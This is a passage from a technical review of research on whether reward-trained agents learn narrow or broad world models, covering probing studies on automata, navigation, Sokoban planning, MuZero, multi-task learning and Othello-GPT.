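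If the first side is right, further training on one reward should gradually remove any knowledge the reward doesn't require. If the second is right, that knowledge may survive indefinitely, and two agents that earn the same reward may have quite different world models. Both sides assume that a trained agent learns at least what its reward requires, but agents often don't.

The argument began with a network trained on good Othello moves, which seemed to have a much worse model of the board than a network trained on random legal moves. This comparison can't settle the matter because, as Allchin (2026) notes in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, such networks learn by predicting the next move, not from a reward.

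### When agents miss what their reward requires

Allchin measured separately how much reward an agent earns and how much it encodes about the hidden state of its task. Each task is a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a few internal states as it reads symbols. In the simplest one, called parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On each step there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It earns 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state (an even count, for parity) and 0 if it doesn't.

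Anyone who knows the automaton can calculate the best possible score. On parity, an agent that controls the last step can always make the number of 1s even, and an agent that doesn't control it succeeds half the time. The agent has a 0.5 chance of controlling that step, so the best success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67% of the best. An agent that controls the last step needs to know whether the count so far is even or odd, and missing a single 1 would give it the wrong answer.

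The agents were recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. Allchin fitted linear probes to read the true state from their activity. The probe's *recovery* is its accuracy compared with always guessing the most common state:

recovery = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy).

For example, if guessing is right 50% of the time and the probe is right 75% of the time, recovery is 0.5. Allchin also trained the same kind of network on correctly labelled states. It learned to identify the state with 100% accuracy, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. So if an agent trained on reward doesn't encode the state, the reason isn't that the network can't.

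Agents trained with A2C, a fairly weak algorithm, did no better than random play on parity, and the probe did hardly better than guessing. PPO, a stronger algorithm, raised the average reward to about 80% of the best possible. The probe then beat guessing by 13 to 20 percentage points, out of a possible 46 or so, depending on how the algorithm assigned credit for the final reward.

In another task, the symbols form a binary number and the agent has to make it divisible by 3. Giving A2C five times as much training on this task raised its reward from 51% to 95% of the best, and the probe's lead over guessing from 2 to 34 points. The same extra training made no difference on parity.

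On the task where more training helped, it also broadened the state representation. This doesn't refute the argument about the button, because that argument concerns agents near the optimum, and these agents started far from it and hadn't yet learned what they needed.

Agents trained on reward also fell further behind as the counting became harder. If the number has to be divisible by k, the agent must keep track of one of k remainders. Allchin compared agents trained by PPO on reward alone with agents that also had to predict the true state during training:

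| Divisor k | Reward, as a share of the best possible | Probe's lead over guessing, as a share of the lead with state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The decline isn't smooth, and results for the larger divisors varied a lot between training runs. But with 11 remainders to track, the network trained on reward alone acquired less than a third of the state information it could acquire with help.

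### Tasks that never forget

The number of states doesn't explain which tasks are hard. An agent that has to make a binary number even needs to track only two states, and this is easy because the last digit alone determines whether the number is even, so the agent can forget the earlier ones. Parity also has two states, but a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so every earlier symbol continues to matter. Parity is an example of a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state.

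To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states each and trained five agents on each one. The state counted as recovered if average recovery was at least 0.5, and reward counted as good if it was at least 85% of the best possible.

| Type of automaton | Total | State not recovered | State recovered, reward poor | State recovered, reward good |
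|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Agents failed to recover the state in 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. A more flexible probe gave almost the same result, so the information probably wasn't just stored in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

Allchin tentatively suggests that the agent gets too little information about which of its early choices were good. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before it. Unless the agent has already learned to react to later symbols, an early choice affects its reward only if the agent controls every step from then on. For a choice made ten steps before the end, that has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's choice on the last step always clearly affects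 the reward.

Most of these agents needed to know the state and did badly without it, whereas the narrow claim predicts that an agent lacks knowledge because it can do without it. In the 106 automata where agents failed to recover the state, their median reward was 48% of the best possible, and reward reached 85% in only two.

The probes may have tested for distinctions that the agents didn't need. To check this, Allchin merged any states that had the same value and the same best actions at every point in the sequence, then scored the probes again. No automaton changed category. The check isn't perfect, because the merged version would still separate two states that call for the same action now but different actions later.

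The 83% figure also doesn't apply to tasks in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. The kind Allchin expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of suitable random automata. Allchin also extracted automata from records of seven real processes, such as loan applications and building permits. None were permutation automata, and agents learned all of them. But the rule that checks the last digit of a product barcode is a permutation automaton, and agents trained on it never learned its state.

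A little direct information about the state helped a lot. With the divisor 5, Allchin showed the agent an extra symbol at each step, which revealed the state about 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. The agent also had to predict this symbol before seeing it. Its reward rose from about 50% of the best possible to 93%, and the probe's lead over guessing rose from about 17 points to 47. Most of the improvement came from seeing the symbols, since agents that saw them without predicting them reached 90% and 38 points. Prediction helped more on sequences longer than any in training, where it raised the reward from 61% to 80%.

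Some agents encoded the state but still performed badly. When the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 points better than guessing, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. In a similar task, Allchin edited the agents' memories to indicate a different state. Three of the five agents changed their choices to match the new state more often than after a random edit of the same size. The other two didn't, so they may not have been using the information. An overseer who looked only at rewards couldn't tell an agent that didn't encode the state from one that encoded it but acted badly.

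### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Other agents have learned more than their designers built in or directly rewarded. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a target in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only how far they had moved and turned, and they earned reward for getting closer to the target and for reaching it. Nothing in the network or the reward encouraged them to make a map.

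In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the target 95% of the time. Their score for path efficiency, which counts failed trips as zero, was 63%. A hand-written rule that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even with an oracle telling it whether to turn left or right. Agents without memory almost never reached the target. Performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travelled 89 metres on average.

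The agents also learned to detect collisions, although they had no collision sensor. A linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in one. The agents could infer a collision when they moved less than they should have.

To find out what else was in the memory, Wijmans and colleagues waited until one agent had reached its target, then gave its final memory to a second blind agent and sent that agent on the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first. It cut out the first agent's detours and sometimes took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. Second agents that began with an empty memory also beat the first agent, so the transplanted memory explained only part of the gain. Efficiency was 13 percentage points higher with the transplanted memory than with an empty one. Memories from an untrained network gave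 no benefit, so the first agent must have learned to record useful information.

The memory was just as useful for the trip back from the target to the start, which the first agent never had to make. This is some evidence that the memory held more information than the first agent's task required, though not much more, because the same walls are in the way in both directions.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and true floor plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The predicted plans were much less accurate than the word "map" might suggest. Some of their accuracy came from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it,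 as in a corridor.

The maps were also selective. Wijmans and colleagues could recover an agent's past positions from its memory better for its main route than for its detours. We would expect this kind of forgetting under the narrow claim, because a dead end matters much less to the agent once it has found its way out.

Agents with a depth camera had all the information the blind agents had and more, but Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in these agents' memories. They suspect that sight allowed easier solutions that didn't require a map. This also fits Wentworth's theorem, since an agent that can see the wall in front of it has less reason to remember where the wall is.

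The blind agents had one reward formula, but their goal varied because the house and the target changed between episodes. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded on every trip in that house but on none in a new one.

The same contrast appears in a much simpler task. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it will keep pulling the left one until further training corrects it. Now suppose the reward moves between the levers repeatedly during training, and the network can see its recent rewards. It can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, without further training each time the reward moves. Both networks maximise the same reward, but only the second has to track which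 lever currently gives it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

A map represents how the world is now, but planning also requires some idea of what actions will do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no model of how actions change the puzzle and didn't train it to predict the next state.

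Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent whether it will later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off that square, and in which direction. These facts concern the future, so nobody can label them until the game is over. Linear probes predicted both from the network's activity far more accurately than similar probes did from the board itself.

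When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Sometimes the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the plans became more accurate as the network kept computing.

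They then tested whether the agent was using these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added vectors from the probes to the network's activity to make it indicate the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%. The edits therefore changed the agent's behaviour as a change of plan should.

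The agent's plans also developed at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues tested the agent after every million steps of early training and found that standing still at the start reliably helped it solve more levels only once the researchers could read its plans well with the probes.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined how a similar Sokoban network plans. Some of its internal units each represent pushing a box in one direction from one square. If the "right" unit for a square is highly active, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The connections between these units encode how each push changes a box's position, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. Negative values at obstacles mark where a route can't go. Taufeeque and colleagues describe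 the connections between units as part of a learned transition model.

Taufeeque and colleagues found some of the transition rules inside the Sokoban agents' network, in the connections that build its plans. The theorems about goal-conditioned agents can't provide this kind of evidence. The finding shows that training on reward alone can produce a transition model.

These findings are much weaker evidence about breadth because, as in Go, almost everything on the board can affect the result. The training levels also varied, so the agent couldn't rely on memorising a few solutions. The network's design probably helped it learn to plan, since it has a separate set of units for each square and repeats its calculations several times before every move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary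 agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The agent formed plans in some situations that were missing from its training: boards with extra boxes and targets, boards where walls appeared or disappeared, and even boards with no player. An agent that had only memorised moves would probably not have done this.

### A distinction that training stops testing

An agent may also learn a distinction early in training and lose it later, because as it improves it stops encountering the situations in which the distinction matters. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with a corridor that has a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent can see where it is and whether it has the key. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 per step. It always starts near the key.

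A competent agent picks up the key and walks straight to the door. Once it is well along the corridor it always has the key, so it can act on its location alone. But if someone starts it next to the door without the key, it tries to open the door anyway.

Suau calls this *policy confounding*, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading link between being near the door and having the key. An agent that wandered at random would often reach the door without the key and learn that the key matters. As an agent improves, it stops arriving without the key, so its training data no longer contains evidence that the key matters. This supports the first side of the dispute about Othello, since better performance can itself narrow a world model.

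The knowledge was unnecessary only on the agent's usual route. Bisimulation, or any other abstraction that preserves the best action in every state, would keep information about the key because the correct move near the door depends on it. "What the reward requires" can therefore mean what an agent needs to act well everywhere, or only what it needs in the situations it actually meets, which is all that training directly tests.

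But whether the agent really loses the distinction also depends on the training formula. Many algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action value Q(s, a), or it can be the *advantage*, which subtracts the average value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the network treats a place near the door as the same state whether or not the agent has the key. On 95% of its visits the agent has the key, moves towards the door and gets a reward of 1 (ignoring the small penalty per step). On the other 5% it makes the same move without the key and gets 0, so the average value is 0.95. If the score is the action value, the successful visits strongly reinforce moving towards the door, while the failures have no effect. If the score is the advantage, each successful visit scores only 0.05 and each failure scores −0.95. The failures then strongly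 discourage moving towards the door without the key, so training favours distinguishing the two cases.

Both formulas give the same update when averaged over enough experience. But real training uses small batches, and a batch may contain no visits without the key. Action values then keep strengthening the habit, while advantages barely change it. Suau found that agents trained with action values in three simple environments failed when they left their usual routes, whereas agents trained with advantages were robust. Batch size and the scaling of the advantages also affected what the agents represented.

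This supports the other side of the dispute. Both formulas have the same reward and the same optimal policy, so that policy can't explain why only one agent took account of the key.

The agent at the door is also an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It walks to the door efficiently, but its designer wanted it to unlock the door. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent has a narrow world model. It may not represent whether it has the key, or it may represent this but have learned to head for the door regardless.

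Suppose the foraging robot trains in a field where food occurs only on red rocks, then moves to one where food occurs only on grey rocks. If it still drives to the red rocks, a researcher could probe its internal activity for information about food. If the probe fails on this robot but works on a similar one trained in a mixed field, the fault probably lies in the representation. If the probe works on this robot, the researcher could edit the activity to indicate that the red patch has no food. If the robot then drives away, it was using that information, and its original mistake may have been a false belief about the patch. If it stays, it may know that there is no food and be looking for red rocks, in which case teaching it more about its world wouldn't by itself make it look for food.

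## What changes when tasks or prediction targets are added

To teach an agent more than a single reward would, designers can add reward functions or auxiliary objectives. With several reward functions, the same agent might have to gather food on some days and find water on others. An *auxiliary objective* is an extra training target, for which the agent usually has to predict what it will observe. In both cases, the training algorithm normally adds all the errors together, so the agent still has a scalar objective.

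An extra reward function gives the agent a reason to represent whatever that reward depends on. It may add nothing if the agent already represents those things. Similarly, an extra value function constrains a transition model further only if it isn't a combination of the others. Prediction differs because nobody has to decide beforehand what will matter. If the foraging robot must predict its next camera image, it will make errors if it ignores rock colour, even though no reward depends on it. It will also make errors if it ignores the shadows of passing clouds, so it may use much of its capacity to model them.

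### How MuZero learns a model from rewards

DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero learns a transition model without ever predicting an observation. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions:

- The *representation function* turns the current observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that stands for the situation.
- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and the expected reward.
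- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and returns its estimated value and a *policy prior*, which is a quick guess at which actions are worth trying.

To choose an action, MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible futures. The search favours actions with a high estimated value or a high prior, and actions it has rarely tried. MuZero then usually takes the action the search tried most often.

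During training, MuZero runs its model through a short stretch of real experience, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step, it adjusts three outputs:

- the predicted reward, towards the reward that the agent received;
- the policy prior, towards the share of the search that went to each action;
- the value, towards the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

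None of the prediction targets (rewards, values and actions) depends directly on what the screen looks like, so the latent state can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict them.

He and colleagues tested how good the resulting model is. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence would earn. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the predictions were very accurate over short periods, but the errors grew the further ahead the model predicted.

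The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked every sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and the model was least accurate about the least likely sequences. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later. This was less noticeable in Breakout, perhaps because the test there looked only five steps ahead instead of ten.

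An agent plans in order to find something better than what it already does, so these errors on unfamiliar actions can undermine its planning. To test how much they matter, He and colleagues removed the policy prior, which steers the search towards familiar actions, and estimated values by playing randomly inside the model. Planning then failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It worked to some extent with the pole, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone in two of the three tasks. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate.

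MuZero's model is therefore like the foraging robot's, which never learned what happens when the robot waits. The choice of targets may not be the only cause, because a model trained to predict images from the same games would also have little experience of actions the agent rarely took. However, He and colleagues suggest that such a model might generalise better when data is scarce, because images provide a richer training signal, but they didn't test this.

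### Adding prediction to MuZero

Anand, Walker and colleagues had already added prediction targets to MuZero in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that can generate any number of levels. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game, tested them on new levels, and scored each game from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible).

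The study compared three kinds of prediction. In *reconstruction*, the network redraws the screen from its latent state. In *contrastive learning*, it distinguishes a frame that came soon afterwards from unrelated frames. In *self-prediction*, it predicts its own future latent states.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a MuZero-style model | 0.45 |
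| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

The second row shows that predicting rewards and values several steps ahead helped even when the agent didn't plan with the model. All three kinds of self-supervised prediction raised MuZero's score further. With contrastive learning, MuZero needed a third as much experience to match the final score of standard MuZero.

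To find out what information plain MuZero had lost, Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to draw the screen from its latent states, without letting this training change them. In the game Chaser, the current latent state contained the character's exact position, but the model's prediction for five steps ahead didn't. An agent trained with reconstruction could still predict the character's position several steps ahead, and it captured other fine details better, such as where the enemies were.

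The positions of the character and its enemies affect the score, so some of the detail that plain MuZero discarded was relevant to its task. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complicated environments, reward alone may be too weak a signal for an agent to learn even the dynamics that its task depends on. Allchin's agents had a similar problem with automata, and a partial signal about the hidden state helped them too.

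Prediction made little difference with ten training levels, but a large difference with 100 or more. This may be because a network can predict ten levels well by memorising them. If so, adding a prediction target broadens what an agent learns only when its experience is varied enough.

### What prediction leaves out

Training on observations can also produce a narrow state representation. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) compares training on reward with training on observations, using a simulated turbofan, a type of jet engine. The engine's parts wear out slowly and collect dust and deposits, called *fouling*. Fouling masks the wear in the noisy sensor readings, and the agent periodically removes the fouling through maintenance. The simulator provides the true amounts of wear and fouling, so the researchers could probe the networks for each.

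A network trained on reward with PPO tracked fouling, which its policy had to react to, and discarded wear. A network trained on the sensor readings alone recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling.

The second network was a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts its own encoding of an observation instead of the raw observation. Its predictions can become easier if the encoding captures things that change slowly. This might explain the result, because wear drifts slowly, while fouling can disappear after maintenance. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, describe a related weakness in models that plan from images. These models were sensitive to slowly changing features that were irrelevant to the task, such as the background, and became less reliable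 when those features changed. To address this, Toso and colleagues added an objective based on bisimulation, which groups states by their rewards and dynamics.

The turbofan study trained a network on sensor readings, froze it, and then trained a policy on top of it with PPO. This agent did as well on the usual reward as one trained on reward throughout, and its network recovered wear better. Presumably the frozen network passed on enough information about fouling for the policy to react to it.

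In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti used a similar method on the video game Pokémon Red. They trained a JEPA on recorded play, froze it and trained a policy on top. From 48 starting points that were not in the training data, this agent earned between two and eight times as much reward as the alternatives. In one alternative, training on reward also adjusted the JEPA, which may have damaged a useful representation. But the difference in reward doesn't show whether the network lost any features, or which ones.

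### How many features a target adds

Suppose the amounts of food and water vary from patch to patch, and a robot has to predict their sum. The robot can't use the sum alone to tell a patch with 3 units of food and 1 of water from one with 1 of food and 3 of water. If it also has to predict food minus water, it can work out both amounts from the two predictions. Asking it to predict twice the sum instead would add no information.

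Vakalis calls the number of independent predictions in a target its *supervision rank*, and tested how it affects what a network encodes. In the test world, four slowly changing quantities and a large, irrelevant distractor determined a 64 × 64 image. A simple probe could read the four quantities from the image with an R² of about 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation that the probe's predictions explain, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) The input therefore contained the information, so any quantity missing from the trained network was missing because of the training.

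The network learned to reconstruct the images and to predict a value. When that value was a single weighted sum of the four quantities, a probe recovered the sum with an R² of 0.49, but its R² for the four quantities together was 0.10. When the network had to predict all four quantities, that R² rose to 0.77.

Vakalis then varied the number of independent values from one to four:

| Independent values to predict | Quantities encoded | R² for all four together |
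|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 |

These figures are averages over three training runs. A quantity counts as encoded if a linear probe recovers it clearly better from networks trained with the extra target than from networks trained without it. In a similar test, giving a single target more weight didn't make the network encode a second quantity, and shuffling the targets between examples eliminated the effect.

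This is the clearest experimental support for the narrow claim, but it relies on the target being a fixed weighted sum. A reward with a more complicated formula can depend on different things in different situations. For example, the robot rewarded for the lower of its food and water levels has one reward but must track both levels. Vakalis therefore warns against assuming that every reward amounts to a single independent prediction.

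Extra targets also matter only for features that the rest of the training leaves out. In another test world, all four quantities were visible in each observation, and the network encoded them just by learning to reconstruct the observations. Adding value targets made no difference. When a cue appeared briefly and then vanished, the network's memory retained it for a while without any reward for doing so. In another test, a network trained without reward inferred a hidden property that could not be determined from any single frame, much as a person might infer friction from how things move.

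But a network may also fail to represent a feature that can be inferred from the data, like the hidden coefficient described earlier. When Vakalis trained the network to predict that coefficient, a probe could recover it with an R² of 0.78. In a second training run, the network only memorised the coefficients of its training episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight. A designer can therefore add a missing feature to a network's representation, but only if they know it exists and have the data to train the network on it.

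What a network encodes is hard to predict from the training loss alone. In one experiment, the network could get the same variable either from the current image or from how the world responded over time. Vakalis predicted that the network would rely on whichever source would increase the loss more if removed. It relied on the image even when removing the other source would have increased the loss more. In borderline cases, the result also depended on chance. Of 20 training runs with identical settings, nine encoded a variable clearly enough to pass the test and 11 didn't.

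All of these worlds were small and artificial, so the exact match between targets and encoded quantities might not hold in larger systems.

### How many tasks it takes

Adding tasks can have much the same effect as adding prediction targets. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied a world with five underlying variables. They scrambled the variables into a complicated input with many more dimensions, then trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about whether random weighted sums of the variables were above zero.

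In Johnston and Fusi's study, a network trained on a single question had a representation with roughly one dimension, just enough to give the answer. Simple decoders read the original variables poorly, even in the part of the space used to fit the decoders. So the network seems to have discarded most of the information it didn't need, as the narrow claim predicts.

With more questions, the network began to represent the five variables in a simple, orderly form. Johnston and Fusi measured this by fitting a decoder on one half of the space and testing it on the other half. One decoder had to answer a new yes-or-no question, and another had to estimate the value of a variable. They also varied the kind of question:

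| Kind of question | Tasks needed for over 90% accuracy on a new question | Tasks needed for an R² above 0.8 on a variable's value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Only one question marked per training example | 11 | 14 |
| Each question applies to only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

The networks learned the actual values of the variables quite accurately, although their training used only yes-or-no answers. The result also held for reinforcement learning, where about ten tasks were enough, even though the agents failed to learn some of them.

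Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a version of this for networks that receive a series of noisy readings. They show that a network that gives the correct probability for every answer must encode the best estimate of all D underlying variables if:

- it has at least D tasks;
- the tasks depend on D independent combinations of the variables;
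- the readings contain some noise.

The proof works because the probability that a quantity exceeds a threshold shows how far the best estimate is from that threshold. Suppose a robot takes four readings of the food and water on a patch, each with a typical error of 2 units, so the average has a typical error of 1. If the robot reports an 84% chance that there are more than 3 units of food, its best estimate must be about 4, because a normal distribution puts 84% of its probability above a point one standard error below the average. If it reports a 31% chance of more than 5 units of water, its best estimate must be about 4.5.

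In general, a correct probability p for the question "is c·x greater than b?" means that

c·μ = b + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p).

Here x is the list of true values, μ is the best estimate of x, and c is a list of weights scaled to length 1. σ is the size of the noise, t is the number of readings, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. D independent questions give D equations, enough to solve for all D variables.

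The robot can then answer questions it never trained on. For instance, it can calculate that food and water together have about a 64% chance of exceeding 8 units. Vafidis and colleagues also show that a simple linear probe should be able to read the estimate from the network's activity, because the curve that networks commonly use to produce probabilities is very close to the normal distribution's cumulative curve.

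Noise matters because without it the correct answer is always a definite yes or no, which shows only which side of the threshold the patch is on. In the experiments, networks trained with noise formed a continuous map of the variables, while those trained without it didn't. With extra noise, training on three tasks could work as well as training on 12 with less noise.

The number of tasks mattered about as much as the theorem suggests. With fewer tasks than variables, the representations were poor. Transformers learned almost perfect representations once there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

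### When more tasks add nothing

The robot could be asked whether a patch has more than 1 unit of food, more than 2, and so on up to 10. These ten questions count as one task under the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, because they all depend on the amount of food in the patch. The robot can answer any number of them without knowing anything about water.

Tasks can also be too unrelated to help. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell at random. Networks trained on 15 of these tasks didn't develop an orderly representation of the five variables, because the tasks' answers had no common pattern. When the training also included 15 of the ordinary questions, the representation stayed fairly orderly even with more than 45 grid tasks.

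This failure mostly concerns the form of the representation. A network must encode roughly where a point lies to identify its cell, so its representation must contain some information about the variables. Similarly, if an animal's tasks depend on only three of five features, Johnston and Fusi expect its brain to represent those three in an orderly form and to retain some trace of the other two. A missing orderly representation is therefore weaker evidence of narrowness than a missing feature.

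Training on several tasks can also make different networks' representations more similar. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes transformers trained on questions about the same map of cities. A network that learned only about distances arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, one that learned about angles arranged them on a surface, and one that learned compass directions split them into clusters. Networks trained on several tasks had representations that were more alike. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that sharing layers between tasks seemed to make networks more likely to separate the underlying variables.

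It may matter a great deal whether the tasks apply at the same time. Vafidis and colleagues argue that a representation has to satisfy all the tasks at once, and that networks that handle one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't separate the variables in this way. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, each network had an output for every question, even when training scored only one answer per example. If a network is given the question in advance, it can discard everything irrelevant to that question, as could the robot that learned its job before surveying a patch.

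Goal-conditioned agents usually receive their goal before they act. Training them on many goals may therefore put less pressure on them to represent everything at once than these experiments suggest.

### Agents trained on many rewards

Most of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the training provides the correct answers. Reward is usually a weaker signal, and adding reward functions may not be enough to broaden an agent's representation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares MR.Q, an agent that learned its representation partly by prediction, with an agent that did not, on sets of up to 12 simulated control tasks. The agent without prediction had just as many tasks, but its representation collapsed into fewer dimensions and it estimated values less accurately.

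According to the paper, some of the difficulty arises because multitask training keeps changing what the agent has to learn. The number of dimensions a representation uses is only a rough guide to its breadth, because it could use many dimensions to describe a few features in detail, or fill some of them with irrelevant information.

Adding both tasks and prediction doesn't guarantee success on new tasks either. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on Meta-World, a set of jobs for a simulated robot arm, and then tested it on unfamiliar jobs without further training:

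| Agent | Success on new jobs after training on 10 | Success on new jobs after training on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0% | 18.5% |

Reconstruction helped MuZero with new levels of the same games, but it made almost no difference when the reward function was new. Training on 45 tasks instead of 10 led to slightly more success on the test tasks for Q-learning, but not for either version of MuZero. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether variety helps, because the two versions of the benchmark use different test tasks. MuZero also learned the 45 training tasks less well, succeeding 77% of the time compared with 98% for the 10.

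Anand and colleagues give several possible reasons for the poor results. The agent's experience came from pursuing its training tasks, so its model may have been inaccurate elsewhere. Training on rewards may also have given too much weight to features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to work out what the new task was, with a memory of only 15 frames. Even a robot arm with a perfect model of how every object moves would fail if it couldn't tell which object to move.

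## Language models as a test of the narrow claim

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss, which is a single number. If training on a single number were enough to make a world model narrow, language models would have narrow ones.

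But this number depends on almost anything that people write about. Suppose a model trains on the diary of someone who walks around the foraging robot's field. Knowing the colour of the rocks helps it predict the word after "the rocks here are", and knowing which patches have shelter helps it predict whether the writer gets soaked in a storm. Each sentence is a slightly different task, and nobody has to list the tasks beforehand. In Vakalis's terms, the target has a very high supervision rank, since the probabilities of 50,000 tokens contain 49,999 independent numbers.

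The training signal can also carry much more information than a typical reward. Each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 15,600 bits. An agent that acts for 1,000 steps and then learns only whether it has won or lost receives at most 1 bit. The agent also receives observations, but they are training targets only if it has to predict them.

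Text and game results both provide less information as training succeeds. When a language model's average loss is 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token text provides 3,000 bits. An agent that wins 90% of its games receives 0.47 bits per game from the results, and one that wins 99% receives 0.08.

Much of the information in text, such as whether a writer prefers "sofa" or "couch", is of little use for modelling the world. A fact that helps predict one token in ten million barely affects the average loss, so a network may never learn it, just as one of Vakalis's networks never learned a hidden coefficient. Thus, although next-token prediction rewards learning about nearly everything, the reward is often very small.

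### A network that reads Othello moves

Researchers can't compare a language model's representation with the whole world, so they often study small networks trained on the moves of a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

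One version trained on games between expert players, and another on games whose moves were legal but otherwise random. Li and colleagues then fitted probes to read each square as black, white or empty:

| Training games | Number of games | Predicted moves that were illegal | Lowest error of the board probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Expert | about 112,000 | 5.17% | 9.4% |
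| Random | 20 million | 0.01% | 1.7% |

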